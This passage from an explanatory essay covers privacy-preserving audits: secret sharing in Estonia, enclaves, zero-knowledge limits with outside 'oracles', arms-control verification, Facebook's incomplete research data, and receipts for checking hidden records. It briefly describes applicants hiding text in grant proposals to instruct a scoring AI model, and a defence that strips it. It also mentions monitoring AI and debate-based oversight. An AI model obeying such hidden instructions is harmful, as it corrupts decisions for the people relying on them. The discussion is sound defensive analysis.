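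In the main study, the ministry and the tax board split every value into three pieces on their own computers, then sent the pieces to three hosts: the Estonian Information System's Authority, the finance ministry's IT centre, and Cybernetica, which makes the Sharemind software used for the calculations. Statisticians at CentAR, a research centre, sent in questions and got back summary results. The study covered 623,361 education records and about 10.5 million tax records, the largest use of the technique on real data that Bogdanov and colleagues knew of. An earlier financial reporting project had handled no more than a hundred records.

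The study did not support the universities' suspicion, at least for bachelor's students. Those in information technology worked no more than students in other subjects, although master's students in the field worked more than their peers. Only about 20% of the information technology students had graduated.

The cryptography protected the data only if the hosts did not pool their pieces, and the hosts signed a contract promising not to. They were separate organisations with their own data centres, but they were not wholly independent. Two belonged to the same state. The third had written the software and, after the first delivery, also supplied the other two with ready-to-run programs. A flaw hidden in those programs could have affected all three hosts. The finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code, but it had no expertise in cryptography and accepted academic peer review of the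 methods instead. Nothing suggests that anyone misused the data, but the risk of a leak was probably higher than one would calculate for three independent hosts.

The chosen version of Sharemind also protected the records only against hosts that followed the rules but tried to learn more than they should. Bogdanov and colleagues considered this protection sufficient for privacy. It would be less suitable for an audit in which one host wanted a particular result.

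Preparing the data took 384 hours and 35 minutes, or about 16 days. The same steps had taken 60 hours on a larger set of invented records when all the machines were on a local network. In the study, the three hosts had to exchange messages over the public internet throughout, and the software did not make full use of the connection. When the statisticians' own connection dropped during a calculation, the servers stopped accepting new calculations. The hosts restarted them about 25 times during the study, and each restart could take a whole working day because three organisations had to act.

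The analysts also made ordinary mistakes that were unusually hard to spot. Sharemind's statistics tool treated a student's income as missing if either of two types of income was blank, so most students appeared to earn nothing. Someone who could see the table would probably have noticed thousands of working students with no income. Correcting the error took about six days of computing, and an analyst then accidentally used the old script, which added more than eight days. Later, a mix-up in the codes for "graduated" and "quit" produced graphs that looked plausible. The team noticed too late to redo everything, and some graphs were unusable.

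This was also a cooperative project in which nobody was under suspicion. Even so, it took nearly eight months from the software licence to the end of the analysis, and the team spent several months explaining the technology to officials and lawyers. Trask and colleagues wrote that the choice of parties to share control was "limited only by" their computing and network resources, but in Estonia the parties also needed contracts and a code review. There are few other cases to compare it with. The Open Data Institute's *PETs in Practice* (2024), which looks at a similar analysis of pay gaps around Boston, describes the number of case studies as still relatively limited.

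### Commitments now and checks later between rival states

Governments might accept that much trouble to verify a treaty. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) asks how the United States and China could each check that the other was obeying an agreement on AI. Either might want evidence that the other was not using civilian data centres for military work or building a superintelligence. An inspector who walked through a data centre would remember what he saw. The governments can instead use a program, because both can examine every byte of it and make sure that it keeps only the agreed result.

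Harack thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial AI models. He does not think anyone should trust enclaves with state secrets, because their designers were not trying to keep out the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests a procedure in two stages, separated in time.

1. The state under inspection runs its computations in private, on hardware that produces commitments to them as they happen. The other state must have good reason to believe that these commitments are genuine.
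2. Later, the first state brings the data from those computations to a highly secure data centre that both states oversee.
3. The centre checks the data against the commitments.
4. The centre runs the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

The inspected state makes its commitments first, so it cannot invent a harmless history once it knows what the inspectors are looking for. As in an enclave audit, the inspecting state can also keep parts of its tests secret, including any dangerous knowledge they contain about biological weapons.

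With only two parties, either one state can open the data on its own or both must agree. Rivals will insist on requiring both, so a state that expects to fail can refuse to bring its data. Such a refusal matters less between great powers than it would between a lender and a tenants' association. A government can treat it as a warning and leave the treaty or rearm, whereas the association can do little more than complain. Adding a third country as a keyholder would allow a two-of-three rule, but each rival would then have to trust that country not to side with the other.

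The scheme also covers only computations on hardware that produces the commitments, so it would not detect work on chips a state kept secret. It would do little for small countries, which would have to rely on the findings of a centre that two large countries controlled. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

### The data holder's power to refuse

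The Estonian study also had the veto that Beers and Toner noted in OpenMined's deployments. The finance ministry's IT centre, which was legally responsible for processing the tax data, could stop the whole system by switching off its server, and the other hosts could not restart the system without the centre's agreement. The education ministry ran no server, so it had to rely on its contracts.

This power helps to persuade data holders to take part. Cybernetica's *Sharemind team earns acclaim from the privacy enhancing technologies awards* quotes the project manager, Baldur Kubo, on how quickly the tax board understood that it now had "unprecedented control" over what others could do with its data. That control is good for a tax authority guarding citizens' records. But a lender could use it to give the public a false picture, even if every published result were correct. It might allow a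 test of its approval rates and refuse one that asked how many applications it had marked as incomplete.

Dividing the power to approve requests among more parties can also hinder researchers. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that especially sensitive AI models could be available for research only when several parties agree, such as funders and groups that protect vulnerable people. This would make misuse harder, but each additional party could also refuse a request. If five bodies must all agree and each independently approves 90% of requests, only 59% of requests will succeed.

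Beers and Toner reply that the technology has at least removed the best excuses for refusing an audit. A company that could run one without exposing its users' data or its trade secrets can no longer cite either as a conclusive reason to refuse. That should make refusing more embarrassing, but companies can still do it.

They therefore want a "safe harbor" that would protect researchers from legal reprisals and account suspensions, in addition to a legal duty to accept important research. Their example of such a duty is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that three US senators announced in 2021. It would require social media companies to provide internal information to researchers with projects vetted by the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder. The foundation would decide which projects deserved access, so it would need oversight too. But it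 could choose projects without a copy of the data, so it would have much less to misuse than an inspector with the files.

US law already requires the PCAOB to inspect accounting firms whether or not they welcome it. A similar law could make audits that use secret sharing compulsory. Suppose every lender had to split its records each month among five public and private bodies, any four of which could run a test together. A tenants' association could propose a test, the lender could not refuse it, and no single body could read a borrower's file. The lender might still supply false records. The five bodies would also need staff, servers and some way to decide which tests to allow, and if Estonia is a guide, the first test could take most of a year. So small organisations could audit large ones, as Trask and colleagues hoped, but they would need the support of institutions with money and legal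 authority.

### When divided control protects the wrong people

Even with the right laws, someone could use these tools to do harm. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic". They imagine a company that trains an algorithm on people's online activity without being able to read it. The company adds differential privacy, which blurs results with random noise so that nobody can trace them back to an individual. It then uses what the algorithm has learned to manipulate the same people, even though all the privacy protections worked as intended. Trask and colleagues also warn that some of these technologies could make it harder to hold people accountable, which might leave society more exposed to money laundering, voter manipulation and discrimination.

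Secret sharing could be especially useful to conspirators. Lenders could use it to agree on interest rates, or to compile a shared blacklist of applicants, without any of them holding a readable file. An investigator who seized one lender's computers would find random numbers. A threshold that stops one corrupt trustee from leaking borrowers' records would also stop one honest employee from exposing the blacklist, because it blocks anyone with too few shares, whatever their motive.

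Privacy law may not catch this either. Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate decided that the students' study did not count as processing personal data, because the hosts saw only meaningless pieces, so the researchers did not need its permission. That study was harmless, but the same reasoning could let a harmful one avoid scrutiny. Lawyers at the University of Göttingen later agreed with the inspectorate about this study, but added that no general rule followed and that someone would have to check each study plan to make sure the system published only summary statistics.

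Deleting the pieces afterwards also makes it harder to correct or recheck the results. The Estonian hosts deleted theirs on 1 July 2015, as agreed, which protected the students but meant that nobody could correct the faulty graphs. If the lender's trustees did the same, an applicant who doubted the verdict could not ask them to run the test again. She would need the lender's original records and a commitment made at the time of the audit to show that the lender had not changed them since.

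## The case that trust is moved, not removed

An applicant who doubts the result of a privacy-preserving audit has to rely on people she has probably never heard of. Engineers wrote the software that sealed or split up the loan files, other engineers reviewed it, and a manufacturer made the chips. An audit's root of trust is the person, company or device whose honesty is assumed rather than checked. Sceptics argue that every privacy-preserving audit has one, so even when people no longer need someone to audit the auditor, they still need someone to audit the chipmaker.

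The general argument predates the technology. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that every measure to stop people betraying trust must itself rest on trust in the end. She asks whether the auditors who check accounts and the police who investigate crimes are themselves trustworthy. She includes "the most elaborate encryption" among the safeguards that she says are never perfect.

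O'Neill also wrote that people who have proofs don't need to trust. Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park explain in *Cryptography, Trust and Privacy* (2022) why this exempts zero-knowledge proofs only narrowly. A security proof covers a system as its designers described it. It usually assumes that the software has no bugs and that the hardware works, and failures there are far more likely than a break in the mathematics. Suppose the programmer who wrote the lender's 5-point rule as arithmetic forgot the condition that every outcome must be 0 or 1. The lender could then record one applicant as 1,000 approvals, and the auditor's software would accept the proof, so somebody has to read the code to catch the mistake.

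WhatsApp's key directory has a similar weakness, because Cloudflare's audit relies on Alice's phone to detect a false key, and her phone runs WhatsApp's own app. Balsa and colleagues point out that the traditional theory of encrypted messaging treats the provider as the enemy and assumes that users get their encryption software elsewhere. In practice, WhatsApp supplies the software and could switch off the encryption in an update. Even users who compare keys with a friend rely on the app to display the right ones. Balsa and colleagues conclude that encryption shifts trust towards a wider community of security experts, which helps the provider win its users' confidence.

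### Power without the data

Trust can also move to a company that gains power without seeing any data. Michael Veale (2023), a legal scholar at University College London, argues in *Some Commonly-Held but Shaky Assumptions about Data, Privacy and Power* that being able to run a protocol can sometimes substitute for having the data. A company that controls the software on millions of phones can have them compute something together. It can learn from the result, and even target advertisements at individuals, without collecting a readable record of anyone. A regulator that looked only for large stores of personal data would miss this power.

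In an audit, whoever runs the platform has the equivalent power. Without opening any loan files, that company could decide which tests the software can express, which chips it accepts and how soon to fix a fault.

Beers and Toner argued that privacy technology takes away companies' best excuse for refusing an audit. Veale's *Denied by Design* (2025) describes how the same technology can give them a new one. Large platforms are encrypting more of the systems that recommend content or allocate services. Some are concerned about privacy, and others hope to avoid liability by "seeing, hearing — and then presumably doing — no evil". Developers can then struggle to get the data they need to improve these systems, and outside researchers have even more difficulty. If the lender ran its scoring model in an enclave that kept no records, it could truthfully tell an auditor that it had nothing to show.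 The auditor would need a legal right to have the test built in before the lender sealed the system.

These critics don't think the cryptography is faulty. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2015) opened *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* by claiming that "cryptography rearranges power", and he wanted his colleagues to produce better defences against mass surveillance. In *'Must Fix Trust'*, Barbereau and van Gend (2025) object to marketing privacy technology as though more encryption automatically meant more privacy and more privacy meant more trust. That criticism is fair, but it applies more to advertising than to a well-designed audit. Veale's point is harder to answer, because an audit can work exactly as designed and still leave one company deciding what anyone may ask.

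### When a check needs a physician or a laboratory

Better software could fix a missing condition in the lender's formula, but in October 2026 Chiesa and colleagues found a limit that it cannot remove, which applies to checks that depend on something outside the data.

Suppose an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that he is fit to work at heights. His employer wants to know whether that is right, but a physician has to judge the records, and the employer should not see them. Or suppose a company's AI system designs a drug, and a possible business partner wants evidence from a laboratory test, or assay, that the molecule does what the company says. If the partner gets a sample to test, it can also work out the molecule's secret structure. Chiesa and colleagues treat the physician and the assay as "oracles", sources that answer questions but whose workings the person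 checking cannot reproduce.

They proved that no method can verify every check of this kind in zero knowledge, even if the checker can spend much longer verifying than the original computation took. The result also holds under a weaker standard of privacy, which lets the checker learn something about the secret but not enough to recover all of it or find another secret that would pass.

The proof uses an imaginary table of test results. Each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and 0 means that the molecule passed. With *m* tests there are 2^*m* rows, and all the entries are random. The company claims that one row is all zeros, meaning that some molecule passes every test, but keeps secret which row it is.

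With 100 tests, the table has about 10^30 rows. Searching the whole table at a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years, but someone who knows the right row can confirm the claim with 100 lookups. A table has no all-zero row with probability (1 − 1/2^*m*)^(2^*m*), or about 37%. In that case the company's claim is false, and the checker should reject it.

Suppose a dishonest company picks a row at random and pretends it is all zeros. Here is a tiny version with two tests and four molecules.

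| Molecule | Real results | Results the dishonest company uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The company follows the honest procedure, except that it uses two zeros in place of molecule C's results. It therefore sends the same messages as an honest company whose molecule C had passed. The checker can look up real results, but those for A, B and D are the same in both cases, so a checker who never looks up C cannot tell the two companies apart and has to give both the same answer.

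A reliable checker must accept one and reject the other, so the checker has to look up C. That is easy in a table with four rows, because anyone can read them all, but in a table with 10^30 rows the checker can find the right row only if the company's messages reveal it. The checker then knows the secret molecule. Spot checks don't avoid the problem either, because a single question about a molecule reveals its whole structure.

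Adding a second AI system doesn't help. Some researchers propose overseeing AI through debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the other debater and the judge can pool what they see, which puts them in the same position as the single checker.

The theorem does not affect ordinary computations on private data. Calculating the gap between the lender's two approval rates requires only its records and a formula, not an outside source, so the lender can still prove the result in zero knowledge. Chiesa and colleagues cite another example, OATH, a system that certifies the fairness of decisions while protecting both the model and its users' data. The lender's audit would raise the problem only if it depended on a judgement, such as whether "you'd be wasting your time"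 was discrimination or honest advice.

The proof also assumes that the test results are random and independent, but similar molecules often behave in similar ways. Chiesa and colleagues have ruled out a method that works for every outside source, though a private check might still be possible for a particular assay.

### Signed answers and the people who sign them

Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way around their finding. The checker in the table had to look up the secret row because it had no other way to tell whether the company had invented its results. If the laboratory signs each result, the checker can tell that the result is not invented without looking up the row. For the employee's medical assessment, the procedure would be as follows.

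1. The physician answers each question about the records and adds a digital signature covering both the question and the answer. Only the physician can produce the signature, but anyone can check it.
2. The AI system's operator keeps the records, questions, answers and signatures private.
3. The operator produces a zero-knowledge proof that it has records and signed answers that support the conclusion, and that all the signatures are valid.
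4. The employer checks the proof with the physician's public key.

Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the theorem is no longer an obstacle. The employer can check the proof quickly, without questioning the physician or seeing a medical record.

The method requires everyone to trust the signer. The physician sees the questions, which reveal the confidential data, and must sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key safe. If the outside source is a database or an AI model, sealed hardware can do the signing, but then everyone must trust the chipmaker again.

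This is still an improvement for the employee. A physician had to look at his records anyway, so nobody new learns what is in them. But if the operator picks and pays the physician, the employer has the same reason for doubt as an investor has about an audit that the audited company paid for. The mathematics also treats an oracle as a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same question, but physicians are not that consistent. An operator that disliked the first opinion could ask for another and prove only that it had a favourable one. To prevent this, the physician could publish a running count of the opinions signed for each operator, or the employer could choose the physician.

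### Who must be honest for an attestation to mean anything

An enclave audit depends on remote attestation, the chip's signed report of which program the enclave is running. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using these reports in a public agency that scores grant proposals with the help of an AI model. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. An auditor receives a signed record that links each proposal to the model, the rules and the score. Bicakci cautions that this shows only that the approved model processed the proposal and that nobody changed the score afterwards, not that the score was fair.

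Even that limited claim requires several parties to be honest, or at least careful.

| Party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip manufacturer | It could certify a fake enclave, or lose control of the keys that would let someone else do so |
| Whoever publishes the list of approved hashes | The list could include a program that nobody reviewed, or an old version with a known flaw |
| The people who review the code | They could miss a backdoor, or notice it and keep quiet |
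| Whoever prepares the data | They could remove something important before the data reach the enclave |
| Whoever has the machine | They could tamper with the hardware |

Data preparation is easy to overlook. In Bicakci's design, software outside the enclave first strips hidden text from each proposal, because applicants might use it to give the AI model instructions. The same step could also remove a strong paragraph, so the system records a hash of the proposal before and after cleaning, along with a report of anything suspicious. An auditor with the original could clean it again and check whether the hashes match.

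The last row of the table describes the most serious weakness in current hardware. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated current enclaves, and Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not designed to stop such attacks. The manufacturers mainly promise protection against software. Bicakci makes a similar promise, that no software outside the enclave, including the operating system and the cloud company's management tools, can read or change what is inside.

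This is awkward for an audit because the enclave is often supposed to guard against the machine's owner. The argument that Google could read the Gemini test's secret questions only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer holds only if nobody at Google would attack the hardware. That is probably a safe assumption for a set of test questions, but it would be less safe if the enclave held a rival's most valuable model.

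Moving the machine to a building that neither side controls alone, as Harack proposes for rival states, would reduce this risk, but both sides would then have to trust its guards.

The reviewers are a different kind of weakness, because the hash of an approved program will match even if they missed a backdoor in it. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) proposes increasingly demanding levels of openness that go beyond publishing and auditing the code. Reviewers would be accountable for what they approved. That seems sensible, though it also adds people to check the reviewers.

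### Why the remaining trust may be easier to manage

People who favour privacy-preserving audits mostly accept that some trust remains. O'Neill didn't think incomplete guarantees made safeguards pointless. She concluded that people have to place their trust with care, and most already do so with tap water and medicines. The case for these audits therefore depends on whether it is better to trust a chipmaker and some code reviewers than to trust an inspector with 100,000 loan files.

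Each reviewer can check the previous one's work without seeing the files or learning, for example, a borrower's income. The chain of reviewers can therefore be any length, and it doesn't have to end with someone who knows everything. But some parties in the chain must still be trusted. A physician who signs answers sees the secret, and a manufacturer that certified a fake enclave could trick people into sending their secrets to it.

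The chipmaker also has less reason to cheat than an auditor whom the lender pays, because Intel gains nothing if a particular lender passes a fairness test. But many audits may depend on the same chip. If 1,000 audits a year each rely on a different supervisor with a 1% chance of failing, about ten will fail in a typical year. If all 1,000 rely on one type of chip with a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 will fail together in about one year in 100 and none will fail in the other years. A chipmaker may well be more reliable than the average supervisor, but its failures would be much harder to contain.

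Using chips from rival manufacturers helps with this, and secret sharing can stop the extra chips from making the data less safe. If each enclave held only a piece of every record, an attacker would have to break several makes of chip to read anything.

What users still have to trust can also be open to public inspection. The Unmitigated Risk blog post *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* describes an Apple system in which the user's device decides whether to accept a server, so the user doesn't have to take Apple's word for it. The messaging app Signal did something similar in 2017, when it used an enclave to find out which of a user's contacts were also on Signal. The app first checked that the enclave was running the expected open-source code. The post argues that attacks on enclaves don't discredit this approach, because they show that people now have a boundary they can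 test and improve.

Apple's system is open to the objection Balsa and colleagues raised about WhatsApp, because Apple also makes the device that does the checking. Signal's arrangement was stronger in this respect, because Signal wrote the app, Intel made the enclave, and anyone could read the code.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, a later version of the proposal on reviewers, acknowledges that public code is no guarantee of security. It cites several serious flaws in open-source software, including a backdoor that a trusted contributor hid in a compression tool used on many Linux systems. Andres Freund, an engineer with no official role in the project, discovered it in 2024 while investigating why logins had become slow. Openness did not keep the backdoor out, but it let an outsider find it and tell everyone. Public logs are useful for the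 same reason, and they are now the standard way to monitor the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

Some people who want close monitoring of AI also see enclaves as a way to limit surveillance. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes the loss of personal privacy as one of the worst ways AI governance could fail. It suggests that the choice between verification and privacy is "perhaps a false dichotomy", because the same hardware can confirm which code is running and keep the user's data private. This argument is good if the alternative is an inspector who reads everything, but weaker if the alternative is no monitoring, because a government that could monitor people without reading their data might find it easier to justify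 monitoring them.

### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Arms control inspectors have struggled with the same problem. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. An inspector has to confirm that the object in a closed container is a real warhead, but the owner can't let the inspector learn how it works. One solution is a detector that measures the object's radiation, keeps the readings inside its electronics and shows only a green or a red light.

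Both countries then have to trust the same box. The owner worries that it secretly stores or transmits the readings, while the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to show green. They can both examine it before the test, but after it has measured a warhead, the owner has good reason not to let the inspector take it apart.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a measurement in which the device never records the secret. A source fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors, where the neutrons create tiny bubbles. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts, so the pattern of bubbles would normally work like an X-ray. To prevent this, the owner secretly puts bubbles in the detectors beforehand, in the negative of the pattern a real warhead produces.

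Suppose a real warhead adds about 300 bubbles at one spot and 800 at another. The owner loads 700 at the first spot and 200 at the second, so both end up with about 1,000. The inspector sees a uniform result, which shows that the object matches a real warhead without revealing its shape.

The random variation in the totals has to match too. Neutron counts typically vary by about the square root of their average. If the owner loaded exactly 700 and exactly 200 every time, the totals would vary by about 17 at the first spot and 28 at the second, and the inspector could use the difference to work out the neutron counts. The owner therefore lets the loaded numbers vary in the same random way as the neutron counts, so that both totals vary by about 32.

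Suppose the owner submits a fake with some of the material missing, and 450 neutrons register at the first spot. The total is 1,150, far enough from 1,000 to expose the fake. The owner could prepare for this by loading only 550. But the inspector also tests a real warhead as a reference, and chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. If the set prepared for the fake goes behind the real warhead, the total there will be only 850. The owner has to guess the inspector's choice, just as the dishonest lender had to guess the coin flip, and succeeds half the time. The chance of passing ten rounds with freshly loaded detectors is 1 in 1,024.

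After an honest test, the detectors contain nothing secret, so the inspector can examine them as closely as he likes. This removes the worst part of the dispute over the box with the green light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston supported the design with calculations but did not test it on real warheads.

The protocol is consistent with the theorem of Chiesa and colleagues, even though it checks a secret object by measuring it. The inspector can have the warhead measured without handling it or knowing its design, whereas the drug company's partner needed a sample that would reveal the molecule.

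Both countries still have to agree that the reference warhead is real. The inspector could pick one at random from missiles on active duty, because a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes just to deceive an inspector. But if the reference is a fake, every identical fake will match it, and the detectors will show 1,000 bubbles at every spot.

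## Are the hidden data true and complete?

A fake reference warhead would defeat the neutron test even if the measurement were accurate, and false records can defeat an audit of the lender in the same way. If 1,000 of the lender's recorded approvals never happened, its proof of a 5-point gap will still be valid. Supporters of direct access and supporters of privacy-preserving audits disagree about whether anyone can detect false records without reading the files.

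Hidden records can mislead an auditor about authenticity, completeness or identity. Authenticity means that the records are genuine, so it fails if the lender changes a refusal to an approval. Completeness means that no records are missing. The lender would pass the audit if it deleted 1,755 refusals from the second group, just as it would by marking them incomplete, and every remaining record would still be true. Identity means that the auditor tested the model in use, so it fails if the lender keeps a fair scoring model for audits and uses another for customers.

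Showing that a claimed thing happens is much easier than showing that nothing else does. Suppose the lender runs its approved model in an enclave and gives every customer who applies online a signed answer. The signatures prove that the approved model made those decisions, but an unapproved model on another computer might be scoring customers who apply by phone. To rule that out, an auditor would need to know about every computer the lender uses. Proving completeness always requires proving a negative like this, and so does proving identity if the auditor wants to know that the approved model is the only one.

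### How Facebook left out half of its American users

Facebook once gave outside researchers a dataset on how people interacted with web links, but it had a serious gap. Academics used the data to study misinformation. Facebook shared them through Social Science One, a research consortium, under conditions much like those of a privacy-preserving audit. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021), in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, report that they could use the data only on Facebook's servers. Facebook had also added random noise to protect individuals. The version they analysed in May 2021 covered 41.7 million links and contained 17 trillion data points.

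On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced that the US data it had given misinformation researchers left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its US users. Researchers had been using the data for two years, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021). Facebook worked out people's leanings from the pages they followed, so the missing users had shown little interest in political pages.

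Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error. Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports that he compared the data with figures Facebook had recently published about its most popular posts. Zuckerman (2021), in *What content is popular on Facebook?*, describes how a Facebook executive had disputed a journalist's lists of popular posts but could not share the data supporting his case. In August 2021 Facebook began publishing some of that data in Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, which lists the 20 most widely viewed domains, links, pages and posts in the United States each quarter. The error had lasted two years, but it came to light within about a month of this second source appearing.

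However, both sources came from Facebook. The comparison revealed an accidental error, but a company that wanted to deceive researchers could have made its two publications agree. Facebook told the researchers that its data on other countries did not appear to be wrong, but the new report covered only American viewers, so they could not use it to check this claim.

The error affected an unknown number of academic papers, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Researchers told reporters that they had lost months of work and that some doctoral degrees were at risk. Bailey and her colleagues had presented their paper two weeks before the announcement. They added a warning that it described only half of US users, whose habits might differ from everyone else's. Cody Buntain, another researcher in the group, said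 they "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) got early access to the corrected data and repeated their analysis. In their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, they estimated what share of clicks on Facebook links went to fake news in December 2018.

| Data | Share of clicks going to fake news |
|---|---|
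| Facebook's dataset with half of US users missing | 10% |
| Facebook's corrected dataset | 7% |
| Nielsen's sample of internet users, limited to the links in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Nielsen's sample, all links clicked on Facebook | 2.5% |

The correction reduced the figure from 10% to 7%, which is still almost three times the figure for all links. Facebook had deliberately left out any link with fewer than about 100 public shares, and people who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links. This deliberate omission distorted the result more than the accidental one, but it was less dangerous because Facebook had disclosed it, so researchers could measure its effect.

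The table also shows an earlier clue that Facebook's data were incomplete. When Allen and colleagues first published their analysis in July 2021, the figure for the same links was 7% in the Nielsen sample and 10% in Facebook's data. They considered other explanations for the difference, such as people using phones rather than computers. The difference disappeared once Facebook added the missing users.

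The error made Facebook's fake news problem look worse than it was, which suggests the error wasn't deliberate, though one researcher reportedly worried that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose.

A zero-knowledge proof would only have confirmed that each researcher's analysis ran correctly on the incomplete data. Facebook also updated the dataset over time, and Bailey and colleagues report that they could not verify what had changed because they had not been allowed to keep a copy. If Facebook had published a hash of each version as a commitment, the researchers could at least have shown which version they used.

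### What the Dailymotion pilot could and could not check

The same difficulty arose when outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study Dailymotion, a French video platform. The pilot was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attacks on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Beers and Toner describe the pilot and similar work at other platforms as the first use of an integrated privacy-preserving tool for outside research on social media.

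The researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm gave extra exposure to sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion put a log on a secure server that listed each video's details and how heavily the algorithm recommended it. As in the 2024 enclave trial, the researchers wrote their code using mock data, Dailymotion approved the code and let it run on the real log, and the researchers then received the results.

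Researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, but it did concentrate attention on a few popular ones. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of the recommendations, while LinkedIn, the other platform studied, spread its recommendations more evenly. The pilot ended in November 2023, after four outside researchers had used the system, according to OpenMined's PySyft case study for the UK government.

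These were useful findings about data that the researchers would not otherwise have been allowed to study. But nothing in the set-up proved that Dailymotion had uploaded the whole log. Suppose suggestive videos made up 10% of a platform's catalogue but received 200,000 of its one million recommendations. If the platform deleted 111,111 of those entries, suggestive videos would account for 10% of the remaining log, and the researchers' code would correctly show that they got no extra exposure in it. There is no sign that Dailymotion did this, and it volunteered for the study. The finding still depends on Dailymotion's honesty and on its engineers not having made a mistake like Facebook's.

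The LinkedIn data were incomplete by design. OpenDP, whose software added the noise that protected LinkedIn's users, says the dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording only the top-ranked post in a user's feed for one session. The data therefore could not show whether an algorithm treated the top position differently from the rest of the feed. As with Facebook's 100-share rule, researchers who know about the gap can limit their conclusions.

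The set-up also did not prove that the log came from the algorithm in use. OpenMined says it avoids one version of this problem by connecting its software to the company's own systems. If auditors received a copy of a model instead, it might stop matching the original as the company kept changing it. Connecting directly prevents such accidental mismatches, but a company could still deliberately connect the software to the wrong system. Beers and Toner mention both deleted logs and swapped models, and leave protection against them to future versions.

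### Signatures at the source and early commitments

Records are easiest to protect when someone first creates them. Bluemke and colleagues suggest using cryptographic signatures to show that data come from a trusted source. For example, the bank that pays out the lender's loans could sign a record of each payment. If 1,000 approvals have no signed payment, the auditor has good reason to ask why, although some applicants may have turned the loans down. If the lender signs its own records, the signatures show only that the lender wrote the records.

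Payment signatures cannot reveal whether a lender has deleted records of refused applications, because a refusal involves no payment. These deletions can be detected if an outside company runs the application form and signs a new number for each applicant, since a missing number then means a missing record. The lender could avoid this check by taking some applications another way.

With monthly commitments, a dishonest lender would have to falsify its decisions before anyone announces an audit, without knowing everything an auditor will ask. A false approval may look odd later if the borrower never makes a repayment. But a lender that knows about the 5-point rule already knows the most important question and can falsify its records from the beginning.

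To verify identity, Bluemke and colleagues propose a trusted public registry of models, audits and findings, much like the public log Schnabl and colleagues use. The registry would not reveal a second model that never signs anything.

### What customers' receipts can show

Applicants are best placed to notice a false record of a loan decision, because they know whether they got the money. The lender could be required to give each applicant a signed receipt stating the application number, the date, the outcome and the hash of the scoring model. A refused applicant could then check whether her record in the lender's hash tree is also marked "refused". If it were not, she could use the receipt to prove that the lender had given two different answers, which she could not do with her word alone.

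Very few people would have to check their records. Suppose the lender altered 1,000 records and each affected applicant independently had a 1% chance of checking. The chance that at least one would find an altered record is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99%. No auditor would need to see any records unless someone complained.

An auditor who doesn't want to wait for complaints can pick 300 records at random and compare them with the customers' receipts. The auditor learns the outcomes of 300 applications but doesn't need anyone's bank statements. If the lender altered 1% of its records, the chance of finding at least one altered record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If all 300 match, the auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false. That is just enough to catch the cheating here, because the lender had to alter 1,000 of its 100,000 records to pass.

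The check is less reliable if customers don't reply or the lender needs to change fewer records.

| What the lender did | How the auditor checked 300 records | Chance of finding at least one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Altered 1,000 records | Every customer produces a receipt | 95% |
| Altered 1,000 records | Half of customers produce one | 78% |
| Altered 1,000 records | Only 10% of the customers with altered records produce one | 26% |
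| Altered 100 records | Every customer produces a receipt | 26% |
| Deleted 1,755 refusals | Picks names from the lender's own list | 0% |
| Deleted 1,755 refusals | Picks names from a complete outside list of applicants | 99.5% |

The 10% response rate matters because refused applicants may have thrown their receipts away or may not want to talk about the refusal. If the lender's true gap were 5.2 points, altering 100 records would be enough, and the auditor would need about 3,000 receipts for a 95% chance of finding an altered record. So the check works worst in close cases, where the lender needs to alter the fewest records.

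A single mismatch could also be a clerical error. If the auditor finds three mismatches in 300 receipts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 2.9%, so the auditor should check more receipts before accusing the lender of changing 1,000 records.

The two rows about deleted refusals show why the source of the sample matters. An auditor who samples from the lender's list can never pick a record that the lender has removed, so the auditor needs another source to find missing records.

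### Checking against records the company does not control

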